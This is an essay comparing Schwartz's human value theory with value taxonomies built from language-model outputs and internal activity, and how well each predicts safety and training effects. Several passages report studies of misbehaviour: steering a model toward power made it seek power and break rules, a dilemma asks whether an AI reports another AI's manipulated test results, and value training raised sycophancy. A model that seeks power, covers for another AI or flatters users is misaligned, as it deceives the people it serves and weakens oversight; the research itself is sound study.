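*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looks for Schwartz's circle in a model's internal activity rather than its words. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 26,334 questions that users had asked chatbots. The model answered with and without an instruction to hold one of Schwartz's values, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. The researchers then subtracted the model's average internal activity for answers that didn't express the value from its average for answers that did, which gave a direction for the value. For each value, they extracted the direction that the instructed and uninstructed answers had in common.

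The researchers reduced the ten shared directions to two dimensions, which kept 72.5 per cent of the variation, and rotated the result to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. For the four higher-order values, the match had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. For the ten separate values, they report only that the match was significantly better than chance. So the model has a rough version of the circle, with the broad groups in place but the order of the individual values less certain.

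The directions also affect behaviour, so they do more than record which words appear in an answer. When the researchers added the direction for power to the model's activity, the model sought more power and broke more rules in a test based on text adventure games. Adding the direction for benevolence had the opposite effect.

Even so, this is limited evidence against new dimensions. The researchers looked for ten directions and found them, but their method could not have revealed an eleventh. The circle may also come from the meaning of the value words, since much of Schwartz's structure can be recovered from the wording of his questionnaire alone. A better test would be to extract directions for accuracy, logic and confidentiality in the same way and see where they fall. If accuracy fell between universalism and security, Schwartz's theory could include it as another point on the circle,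 but if it pointed away from the plane of the map, the case for a new dimension would be much stronger.

### Human vocabularies also depart from Schwartz

Biedma et al. and Ye et al. compare a vocabulary drawn from models with Schwartz's theory of human values. Differences between the two could come from the models or from the lexical method. Studies that applied the lexical method to people help distinguish these causes.

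The best documented is a study that started from Dutch, Austrian and Spanish value words and looked for a structure common to all three. It also found five components, including one for status and prestige and another for competence and self-realization. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz notes with surprise that none of them was about security, which he considers central to human motivation. He also reports that the study's researchers had earlier found circular arrangements of Dutch and Spanish values that differed from his own.

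So a lexical study of people can produce five components, one of them about competence, and leave out a value that Schwartz considers basic. If a study of language models had produced the same result, readers could easily have taken it as a sign of non-human values.

Schwartz's answer to the lexical researchers would apply equally to the builders of model taxonomies. He says his theory is that whatever values people name will fall somewhere on the circle, and that it was never meant as a complete list of value words. When he examined a finer division of the three countries' words, he found six values much like his own: power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. He also cites a study that recovered his circle from a questionnaire built from Estonian words rather than from his theory.

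He also criticises the use of principal component analysis, because its components can combine items that measure different things. Ye and colleagues used the same technique, and their very broad Social Responsibility factor shows the same weakness.

This defence could make the theory impossible to refute, since almost any value resembles something on the circle. Schwartz adds that a sphere might describe values more accurately, and that their order would change somewhat depending on the angle from which it was viewed. A third dimension could accommodate Rationality, but it could also accommodate most other exceptions. The prediction that correlations rise and fall once around the circle is more useful because data can contradict it.

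*The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues, 2017) replied to each of Schwartz's points and compared how well the two approaches cover the range of values. Researchers therefore disagreed about whether his list misses any human values before the debate about language models began.

Competence also appears in older theories of human values. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) counts Rokeach's list among the most cited. Rokeach separated terminal values (ends worth pursuing) from instrumental values (ways of behaving), and divided the instrumental values into moral ones, such as being honest, and competence ones, such as being logical. His list also included "capable", "helpful", "intellectual" and "responsible". Much of what the model-derived taxonomies add to Schwartz's framework was therefore already in Rokeach's work,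 which Schwartz started from.

### The job or the kind of being

Models might emphasise values such as accuracy and confidentiality because they are a different kind of being, without bodies or families, or because they do a particular job. To tell which, researchers need to compare people and models, both when they are doing that job and when they are not.

| | No particular job | Working as an adviser or assistant |
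|---|---|---|
| People | Schwartz's surveys, lexical studies | No comparison group in the studies that built the taxonomies |
| Models | Base models, story morals | ValueLex, the five factors, Claude's conversations |

The new taxonomies rest on a comparison between the bottom right of the table and the top left, which differ in both role and kind of being, so either could explain a difference in values. Tulu 2's list of values, which included confidentiality, integrity and objectivity, could as easily have come from an accountant describing her work.

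Language models express professional values less outside the assistant role, which suggests that the role explains these values better than the kind of system does. Base models listed family, religion and money, and models that had to interpret a novel as a person would expressed security and benevolence. But base models lack both assistant training and an assistant's job, so they can't show which of the two matters more.

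Huang and colleagues also recorded the values that users stated, which allows a partial comparison with people. Six values are among the ten most common for both users and Claude: authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, thoroughness and accuracy. Users also stated precision, simplicity and directness, but benevolence and security are not in their top ten. Users were often describing the text or code they wanted rather than what guides their lives, and Claude chose the labels for both sides, so these conversations are weak evidence that people too need a taxonomy centred on good work.

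Researchers could assemble a proper control group without much difficulty by asking advice columnists, librarians and financial advisers the 123 questions that Ye and colleagues put to models, then scoring the answers with the same software. It would be easier to start with the 791 human-written blogs that the same team has already scored on Schwartz's values. If the team scored the blogs on all 123 values and a Rationality factor appeared there too, that factor would not be peculiar to models.

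Some values might still set models apart. A human adviser has little reason to care about the kind of explainability people demand of software, or about telling people that they are talking to an AI. If models consistently expressed such values, human professionals did not, and the values varied independently of everything on Schwartz's circle, the difference would come from what models are rather than from the job they do.

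## Do the model-derived taxonomies agree with one another?

If language models have a value structure of their own, researchers who look for it separately should find roughly the same one. So far they have reported three dimensions in the words models list, five factors in the advice models give, and first five domains and then four axes in Claude's conversations. The counts alone matter little, because each team had its own rule for deciding how many groups to report. A better test is whether the taxonomies group the same values together.

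### The results side by side

Research on the personality and behaviour of models is a useful comparison because it also looks for structure in what models produce. Its findings need not match those on values, since a trait is a habitual way of behaving and a value is something treated as important. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* applied the lexical method to 400 interview-like interactions with various models, rated on adjectives that people use for personality. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of agents at work, using a language model to label what the agents did at each step and a standard dictionary program to count the kinds of words the agents used. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, measured 20 patterns of behaviour and looked for a direction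 inside the model that controls each one.

| Source | Result | Raw material | Subjects | Statistic | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | Competence, Character, Integrity | Lists of value words | 525 combinations of model and sampling settings | Factor analysis of co-occurrence, then clustering by meaning | 32, from several developers |
| Ye and colleagues | Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence, Rationality | Advice on 123 dilemmas | 693 combinations of model and prompt | Principal component analysis | 33 assistants from 2023–24 |
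| Huang and colleagues | Practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal domains | Real conversations | 308,210 conversations | Counts, and clustering by meaning | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic | Deference vs. Caution, Warmth vs. Rigor, Depth vs. Brevity, Candor vs. Execution | Real conversations | 309,815 conversations | Dimensionality reduction | Three Claude models from 2026 |
| *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* | Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion, Simple-Mindedness | Adjective ratings of behaviour | 400 interactions | Factor analysis | Various |
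| Zhao and colleagues | Planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist | 27,803 records of agents' work | 80 models | Two factor analyses, one of actions and one of wording | 80, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 behavioural mode axes | Choices in 3,200 scenarios | Nine models | Differences in internal activity | Open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma |

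The behavioural mode axes differ from everything else in the table because Liu and colleagues chose the 20 patterns in advance, from human questionnaires on personality, risk and conformity. For each pattern they wrote scenarios with two sensible options. In a scenario about organisation, for example, a model can start from a loose arrangement and adapt it, or set up fixed categories first. They also wrote a reason for each option. The axis used for steering is the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets of reasons.

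The axes show that a human list can describe and steer a model's behaviour, but this method, like the search for Schwartz's values inside Qwen2.5-7B, finds only the values researchers chose to look for. An axis's name can also misdescribe its effect. When Liu and colleagues derived axes from finished answers instead of reasons, the axes still moved the model towards the target option, but often by making it dismissive or lazy.

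### Similar names, different contents

Three themes recur in the value taxonomies: competence, concern for others and caution. Competence is a dimension in ValueLex, Self-Competence among the five factors, and both the practical domain and the Execution end of an axis in Claude's conversations. Concern for others appears as Character in ValueLex, Social Responsibility among the five factors, and the social domain and Warmth in Claude's conversations. The personality factor Antagonism sounds like its opposite. Caution appears as Rule-Following among the five factors, and as the protective domain and the Caution end of an axis in Claude's conversations, but ValueLex has only traces of it, such as confidentiality.

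Standards of knowledge are almost a fourth theme. Rationality and the epistemic domain are dimensions devoted to them, and Rigor is one end of an axis, but ValueLex includes them under Competence. Other dimensions hardly recur. ValueLex has nothing like Risk-Taking, and only Claude's axes include a contrast between depth and brevity. Zhao and colleagues' talkative factor sounds related, but it measures whether a model writes in full sentences, not how much it writes.

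Agreement at this level is weak evidence of a structure unique to models. Someone sorting the qualities of a good doctor would probably also arrive at skill, kindness and care, and the lexical study of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish values found a competence component in people. Comparing where the taxonomies place individual words is a stricter test. This table shows where ValueLex and the five-factor system place seven values they share.

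| Value | ValueLex | Five-factor system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Social Responsibility |
| Knowledge | Competence | Social Responsibility |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-Following |
| Reliability | Competence | Rule-Following |
| Empathy | Character | Social Responsibility |
| Accessibility | Integrity | Social Responsibility |
| Justice | Integrity | Social Responsibility |

Social Responsibility includes words from all three ValueLex dimensions. The four Competence words are split between two factors, and neither is Self-Competence, the factor with the closest name, which contains values such as confidence, impact and recognition. Both taxonomies therefore include a dimension named for competence, but the values in it differ.

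Caution has a similar problem. Its opposite is boldness in the five-factor system but giving users what they want on Claude's axis. An assistant that advises against a risky investment might look cautious in both, but one that declines to write a misleading advertisement is cautious only on Claude's axis.

The same word can even refer to things that have little in common. Zhao and colleagues call an agent "responsible" if it writes as if working alongside the reader, with words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". In the five-factor system, "responsibility" goes with order and prudence. Zhao and colleagues' version is closer to what Anthropic calls warmth, and some models appear in both studies. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three Claude models Anthropic studied, yet it is among the least "responsible" of the 80 that Zhao and colleagues compared. Nobody could have predicted one result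 from the other, but both can be right, because Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 only with other Claude models, in conversation, while Zhao and colleagues compared it with models from many developers, at work on tasks.

### Frequency and variance

Some of the disagreement comes from using different statistical methods. Counting shows which values are common, while factor analysis shows how subjects differ.

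| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Boldness | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Prudence | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Accuracy ranks first by average score, but a factor analysis leaves it out because it doesn't vary across the three models. Boldness and prudence correlate at −1, so the analysis returns a single factor that runs from bold to prudent. Yet accuracy may govern every answer. All three models may decline to make a bold claim if it would be false, and the analysis would miss this because it only picks up differences between models.

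If we add a careless Model D that scores 3 on accuracy and 5 on both boldness and prudence, accuracy now varies. Its correlation with boldness is exactly 0, so it becomes a separate dimension. The choice of models can therefore determine whether a taxonomy has a dimension for accuracy. Ye and colleagues included many small models, which probably vary more in how well they reason than the best assistants do, and this may have helped Rationality emerge.

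Zhao and colleagues remove shared habits on purpose. For each feature, they calculate the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models),

and drop the feature if it is below 0.10. Accuracy in the three-model example would score 0. Of their 318 candidate features, 118 were reproducible within a task and consistent across tasks, but 39 of those failed this last test. The rule is sensible for telling agents apart, but it means that the six factors can't serve as a list of what agents care about or usually do.

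Common values don't always disappear, however; the problem arises when a value is present in nearly every conversation. Transparency was one of Claude's most common values in 2025, but it was missing from most conversations, so it could still vary. It is among the strongest contributors to both Rigor and Candor in Anthropic's later study.

### Differences between models, prompts or conversations

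Even two factor analyses of the same values can disagree if they compare different things. Zhao and colleagues compare models, Anthropic compares conversations, and Ye and colleagues compare models under different instructions. Each pair of numbers in this invented example gives the warmth and then the rigor of one conversation.

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
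| Model A | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Model B | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |

Within each model, warmer conversations are always less rigorous, but warmth and rigor go together between models because Model B has more of both. A researcher who compared conversations within a model would report an axis from warmth to rigor. One who compared the averages of many models like these would put both values in one factor and perhaps call it quality. Social Responsibility, which includes both empathy and accuracy, looks rather like this combined factor.

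The setting also affects the results. Liu and colleagues tested each model in four settings: choosing for itself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task, and doing the task. Within a setting, the profile of 20 patterns was very stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios. Between settings, the correlation averaged 0.76 and fell as low as 0.37 for one model. The two kinds of advice matched best (0.89), while choosing for itself and doing a task matched less well (0.63). ValueLex uses models' answers about themselves, the five-factor system uses advice, and Zhao and colleagues use tasks, so some disagreement was likely even if all three had studied the same models with the same statistic. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each pattern appeared, not which patterns go together, but a change in the patterns' strength can easily change which ones go together.

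The starting vocabulary also limits which factors a study can find. Antagonism and Simple-Mindedness came from a list of adjectives that people use to describe personality, which includes many words for faults. A model asked for its values is very unlikely to produce "hostile" or "simple-minded", so ValueLex had little chance of finding either factor.

These explanations make the disagreement less surprising, but they don't show that the taxonomies agree. To test that, researchers would have to score the same models on several taxonomies. They could start with ValueLex and the five-factor system, which both cover versions of GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral, Tulu 2 and Baichuan. If Baichuan's lean towards Integrity in ValueLex had no counterpart in its five-factor scores, it would be hard to argue that the two taxonomies describe the same structure.

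### Does a taxonomy just return the developer's brief?

The themes that do recur probably come from training. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a taxonomy drawn from the assistants' outputs may reflect those instructions. Competence would then be another name for helpfulness, and caution for harmlessness. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models with more of this training generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions. The base models' very different word lists in ValueLex also support this explanation.

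Using about 16,000 pairs of answers, Ye and colleagues calculated which score on each factor of the five-factor system best separates the answers people preferred from those they rejected. On a scale from −1 to 1, this target score was −1 for Risk-Taking and 1 for the other four factors. Only five of Schwartz's ten values had a target of 1. The rest, including power, achievement and self-direction, had targets between −0.1 and 0.1. The targets show the direction of a preference better than its strength, because a small but consistent preference is enough to push a target to the end of the scale. Still, human raters push models in a clear direction on all five factors, but on only half of Schwartz's values.

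Developers can't be sure that training worked, so it is useful to check whether a model learned the values in its brief. One could defend taxonomies drawn from the model's outputs as a way to do this, but the brief itself would make a better checklist. If a developer asks for ten values and training instils only eight, a list built from the model's answers will contain those eight. The model will score well on all of them, and the list will omit the two that training failed to instil.

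Factor analysis has the opposite weakness, because it detects only values on which models differ. If training made every model equally honest, no factor would contain honesty. A count of values therefore tends to find the intended values that training instilled successfully, while factor analysis finds those it instilled unevenly. Even that interpretation is uncertain for Ye and colleagues' data, because they deliberately used prompts that increased the differences between models.

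The reply is stronger when the taxonomy reveals something the brief left open. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, names warmth, caution and honesty, and all three reappear in the axes. The constitution doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, but Anthropic found that they do vary, "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". You also couldn't learn from a list of good qualities that Claude tends to be less rigorous when it is warmer. A taxonomy built from outputs is most useful for finding side effects and trade-offs like these.

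People learn their values from parents and schools, and nobody calls Schwartz's theory circular for that reason. But no single author writes the instructions for human upbringing or revises them regularly, as a developer can for each new release of a model.

### When the models change

If training shapes the taxonomy, new training may make it out of date. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models are more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less talkative (−0.36), energetic (−0.53) and "responsible" (−0.68). They suspect that developers now train agents to plan and be terse rather than to chat. The change also appears within model families such as Claude, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two most "responsible" models and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are among the least. Even neighbouring releases can differ. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lean slightly in opposite directions on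 three of Anthropic's four axes.

A taxonomy fails when its values stop correlating as they did, or when every model scores the same on a dimension, so that the dimension no longer distinguishes them. A shift in scores alone doesn't invalidate it, just as a population can grow taller without making height a bad measure. Zhao and colleagues tested their factors by leaving out each of the 12 kinds of task in turn. Leaving out each generation of models in turn would show more directly whether the factors will last.

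Some evidence suggests that structure depends on the model. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) used simulated people to repeat the research behind HEXACO, a six-factor theory of human personality. The dimensions were consistent within GPT-4 but varied between models. These dimensions describe characters the models played, so the result applies only indirectly to the models' own values.

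Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) recognize the risk of borrowing a taxonomy derived from one model family. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, they had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. To describe the models' reasoning, they cut the list of values from Claude's conversations to 48 that suited such disputes and had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign up to five of them to each argument. They stress that the list comes from "a *specific* model family" and treat their results as a description of how models argue within that set of values.

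The borrowed list picked up differences between developers, so a list from one family can be useful for another. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the other two models appealed more to empathetic dialogue. But if GPT-4.1 relied on a consideration that never appears in Claude's responses, the labeller would have had to leave it out or force it into one of the 48 values. The labels are also fairly rough. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement as the number of values two labellers share divided by the number that either of them picks. Two sets of five values score 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three, and 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four. Gemini's agreement with a person was 0.53, and its agreement with itself on a second run was only 0.64.

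Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose that every profile of an AI system should have a version and a stated domain, and that researchers should monitor it for drift. Version and domain labels would also suit taxonomies. For example, "the values of language models" would become "the values of 33 assistants from 2023 and 2024, when advising users in English".

Schwartz's scale has the opposite problem. It stays the same across model generations but may keep measuring the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on his ten values grew closer together between GPT-2 and GPT-5, but those scores could not show whether the same models had grown apart in rigor or candor. Two assistants could have identical Schwartz profiles even if one checked its claims and the other made them up. However, a value that looks irrelevant now may matter later.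 Power is hard to see in a chatbot that edits letters, but it matters in an agent that controls accounts and other software. A list that had dropped power for lack of use would miss that change.

Researchers could revise a model-derived taxonomy and keep new results comparable with old ones by scoring the same group of models on both the old and new lists. Statisticians who track prices do something similar when a basket of goods goes out of date. They price the old and new baskets for one period and join the two series there. Researchers would have to score the old models while they were still available, and developers regularly withdraw them.

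## Which taxonomy better predicts what a model does?

Schwartz defines values as guiding principles, so a score for a value should help predict conduct. A value can be said to govern a model's behaviour if its score predicts choices in cases not used in the scoring, or if changing the value changes the choices. The second test is harder to pass by accident, since a score can track behaviour merely because training shaped both.

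A fair comparison of two taxonomies would use the same answers and the same scorer, test the predictions on models not used to set the weights, and account for the number of values in each taxonomy. The usual method gives each value a weight and adds up the weighted scores. With p values, such a formula can put almost any p + 1 models in any order, so ten values can reproduce any ranking of 11 models, while five can do so for only six. A longer list will fit the models used to set the weights better, even if its values are irrelevant, and may predict new models less accurately.

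### Picking the safer of two models

Ye and colleagues set their five factors directly against Schwartz's values, which none of the other studies in this section does. They used SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark that gives each model a score out of 100, and followed the procedure of Ye and colleagues' 2024 paper:

1. They put 100 randomly chosen prompts from the benchmark to each model.
2. ValueLlama scored the answers on each value system.
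3. A linear classifier learned a weight for each value and picked the model with the higher weighted total as the safer one.
4. They counted how often the classifier picked the safer of two models, over 30 random splits of the data.

| Value system | Dimensions | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 5 | 87% (±9) |
| Schwartz, higher-order values | 4 | 81% (±15) |
| Schwartz, basic values | 10 | 74% (±16) |

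All three systems predict safety better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. They were tested on the same data with the same scorer, so this is a better comparison than the one based on fit statistics.

The six-point lead over Schwartz's four higher-order values is a fairer and more informative comparison than the 13-point lead over his ten values. The ten values divide the same circle as the four, only more finely, so they should contain at least as much information. Their worse performance suggests that the classifier overfit a small sample.

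Six points is not much here. The 693 subjects behind the five factors play no part in this test, which rests on the 17 models with safety scores. Six of them are versions of Qwen1.5, and the 17 come from only seven families if we count Vicuna with Llama 2, from which its developers made it. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the 30 splits, and the splits were independent, the margin would have a standard error of

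√(9²/30 + 15²/30) ≈ 3.2 points.

But every split draws on the same 17 models, so the true uncertainty is larger. For example, a split that held out five models would have ten pairs, so each pair would be worth ten points.

Many of the pairs are also nearly tied. Nine of the 17 models have safety scores between 93.5 and 97.7, and two differ by only 0.01. Those nine form 36 of the 136 pairs. A classifier that got the other 100 pairs right and guessed at random on these 36 would be correct on 118 on average, or 87 per cent. Much of the difference between 81 and 87 per cent could therefore come from how a system happened to order models that are about equally safe.

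Another result from the same models depends on only three of them. Ye and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between how safe a model is and how consistent its factor scores are across two sets of questions. The three least consistent models (the first Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 1.8B) are also the three least safe. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of about zero.

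The test is also nearly circular, because it uses safety-related values to predict safety. ValueLlama scored answers to the benchmark's own prompts. "Safety" is one of the values in Risk-Taking, with a negative loading, and Rule-Following includes "legality" and "law-abiding behavior". A model that helps with an illegal request will score badly on these values for the same reason that it scores badly on the benchmark. The scores are useful if a company wants an interpretable summary of how a model handles harmful requests, but a value that governs behaviour should also predict how the model handles other kinds of requests.

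A result in the 2024 paper narrows the claim further. Ye and colleagues compared ways of measuring values and, for each, reported the score of the best of four human value theories, which was 56.7 per cent (±26.0) with questionnaires and 85.6 per cent (±14.1) with free text. Geert Hofstede's list of cultural values, which includes long-term orientation and individualism, predicted safety better than Schwartz's did. So with free-text scoring, a taxonomy made for people came within about a point of the five factors. The five-factor system did better than Schwartz's, but there is little evidence here that this was because it came from models.

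### Training a model towards a value profile

The second comparison tests the taxonomies by changing a value. It builds on *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that developers describe the values they want as a profile on Schwartz's ten dimensions and train a model until its answers match that profile.

The evidence for the ten dimensions included 5,000 labelled answers to 2,500 provocative questions. GPT-4 marked whether each answer supported, opposed or had nothing to do with each of 58 narrow values, and three annotators with psychology degrees corrected the uncertain cases. When the question was what a hitman costs, an answer that warned against hiring one supported conformity, security and benevolence, while an answer that quoted prices opposed conformity and security and supported achievement.

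When Yao and colleagues plotted 500 of the answers by their values, safe and unsafe answers fell largely into separate regions. Schwartz's values can therefore distinguish the two, although none of them is called safety. But GPT-4 presumably marked the second answer as opposing security because it was dangerous, so the labels partly depend on whether an answer is safe. "Achievement" also seems to have meant doing what the user asked, whereas Schwartz defines it as personal success by social standards.

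Ye and colleagues extended the method to any value system. They derived a target profile from people's preferences between pairs of answers, then trained a model toward it by reinforcement learning. The penalty was the distance between the target profile and the values in the model's answer. If the target for Risk-Taking is −1 and an answer scores 0.4, that factor adds 1.4 to the penalty. Finally, they scored the trained model for harmlessness and helpfulness.

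| Value system used in training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, original method | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz, revised method | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five factors, revised method | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Higher is better in both columns. Ye and colleagues write that their system reached the "lowest harmlessness", but they describe the move from −1.52 to −1.40 as an improvement, so −1.26 must be the best result.

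The five factors do better on both measures, by only 0.03 in helpfulness and by 0.14 in harmlessness. The harmlessness margin is about what Ye and colleagues gained by changing the method and keeping Schwartz's values (0.12). They replaced the scorer, derived the target from data instead of setting it by hand, and removed a rule that ignored weak scores. The choice of taxonomy thus mattered roughly as much as these technical changes. Ye and colleagues give one result for each system and no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training, so a difference of this size could be chance.

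The two target profiles also differ in that half of Schwartz's values, but none of the five factors, have targets at or near zero. This has little to do with which values the profiles name, but it meant that training penalised an answer for clearly favouring achievement or self-direction, even if that was good advice. Hedonism, oddly, received a target of 1, although Yao and colleagues had set it to 0. A Schwartz profile that left out the values with no clear target would have been a stronger baseline.

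The two contests give conflicting results for Self-Competence. Its target in the profile is 1, so training raises it. In the safety test, however, it had the largest weight of the five factors, and that weight was negative (−0.89), so a developer who followed the profile would raise the factor that best predicts an unsafe model. The results probably conflict because people choosing between two answers reward confidence and initiative, while the benchmark rewards refusals.

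### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a third list. Their system, LitmusValues, has 16 value classes, including truthfulness, privacy, care, protection, freedom, creativity and sustainability. They drew the classes from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, with some guidance from Schwartz and other theorists of human values.

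Chiu and colleagues measured models' priorities by making them choose between two actions in a dilemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas by expanding 1,040 short questions about AI risk, and the study used 3,000 of the results. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude also listed the values that support each action. If a model reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Each value then receives an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises with every win and rises more for a win over a highly rated value.

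The flagship models all ranked privacy first or second, but they differed on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth or eleventh. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, the answers gave a different order, with privacy 14th for both models. The correlations between stated and revealed rankings were −0.12 and −0.32, neither clearly different from zero with 16 values. So using a list written for AI systems did not make the models' statements about their priorities more informative.

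To link values to behaviour, the researchers first calculated a relative risk within the dilemmas:

relative risk = probability of a risky behaviour when the value supports the action / probability when it does not.

For power seeking, the figure was 2.89 for creativity and 0.22 for truthfulness. Care raised the risk of deception (1.69) and privacy violations (1.98), presumably because people who want to protect someone may lie or pry. However, Claude assigned both the values and the risks, and some are related by definition. For example, Claude will rarely label the same action both truthful and deceptive.

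The test on HarmBench is more convincing because it uses new cases. HarmBench measures whether a model helps with misuse such as cybercrime or biological weapons, none of which appears in the dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues correlated the value ratings of 28 models with their HarmBench scores, where a higher score means a safer model. Six of the 16 correlations were significant:

| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
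|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

If none of the values were related to misuse, about one of the 16 would reach significance by chance, so six significant results are encouraging. But the six are not independent, because a value can rise in the ranking only if others fall. With a strict correction for 16 tests, a correlation across 28 models would have to be about 0.54 or stronger to be significant, and only sustainability would pass. Chiu and colleagues tested the values one at a time, so we don't know how well the whole ranking would predict the score of a model left out of the analysis.

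These results conflict with Ye and colleagues' findings on concern for others. Social Responsibility, which includes empathy and well-being, had a positive weight of 0.81 in the safety classifier, whereas care is associated with lower safety on HarmBench. The two scores measure different things under similar names. ValueLlama measures whether a model's answers support a value, and nearly every safe answer supports people's welfare. The dilemmas measure whether a model chooses a value at the expense of others, and a model that puts care above a rule may also break a rule when a user tells it a sad story.

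The HarmBench comparison did not include Schwartz's values as a baseline. Adding them would only require relabeling the actions in the 3,000 dilemmas and recalculating the ratings from the models' existing choices.

### What else changes when training instils one value

Developers also need to know how training on one value will affect the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They reduced Anthropic's constitution to 66 specific values, such as not telling white lies, and trained four open base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They used two training methods on each model, one that rewarded the better of two answers and one that had the model imitate good examples, which gave eight versions of the experiment.

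Each trained model then faced scenarios in which two of the 66 values recommended different actions. If a model followed a value in a share a of its scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. The result is a 49-by-66 grid of effects, which Liu and colleagues tried to predict from how similar the values were before training.

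Similarity in meaning, measured by comparing embeddings of the values' descriptions, barely predicted the grid, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it acted on each value, and reached 0.45. The highest possible figure was 0.89, because a similarity measure is the same in both directions, while training on value A can affect value B differently from how training on B affects A.

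This counts against any taxonomy that groups words by meaning, as ValueLex and *Values in the Wild* both do, because two values can be similar in meaning and respond quite differently to training. Schwartz's circle might have done better, since it describes which values people can pursue together, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

The study compared three taxonomies. Its own, ValueMap, uses the internal activity of one Olmo model to sort the 266 second-level values from *Values in the Wild* into four groups: attunement (supporting people and relationships), rigor, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. The study then checked whether values in the same group had similar effects when a model was trained on them. Each taxonomy's score is the number of standard deviations by which it beats random groupings of the same sizes.

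| Taxonomy | How its builders grouped the values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | Internal activity of a model | 2.61 |
| LitmusValues | A language model's judgement, using 16 classes informed by human theories | 1.62 |
| *Values in the Wild* | Similarity of meaning | 0.95 |

If random groupings follow a normal curve, about one in six would do as well as *Values in the Wild*, one in 20 as well as LitmusValues, and one in 200 as well as ValueMap. ValueMap came first in all eight versions of the experiment, though in one it led LitmusValues by only 2.15 to 2.12. ValueMap's builders formed its groups from a different model and a different list of values, but they had chosen their clustering method using the 66 values and two of the four trained models, so the test is only partly on new cases.

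The comparison is also an uneven test of the value lists, because only ValueMap had information from inside a model. Its lead may come more from that information than from its categories. Schwartz's framework is tested only indirectly, as one influence on LitmusValues, which beat the taxonomy drawn purely from Claude's conversations. It could be tested directly, without new training, by assigning the 49 trained values to Schwartz's four groups and computing the same score.

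Liu and colleagues also found that the similarities between values were much the same across the eight model versions they examined, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is better evidence of a common structure than the overlapping names in earlier taxonomies, though all the models were Olmo or Qwen and all the values came from one company's document.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained 64 Qwen models, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted an answer that went against those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets of values with similar internal activity returned to their values more often (a correlation of 0.43). How similar the values' descriptions were did not reliably predict this (0.12).

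In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with 15 values and eight open models. They used the labelling prompt from *Values in the Wild* to find pairs of answers in which only one expressed the chosen value, then rewarded that answer. The models expressed the chosen value more often, along with related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer. Each of the 15 values made them more validating and sycophantic, and made their language more human-like.

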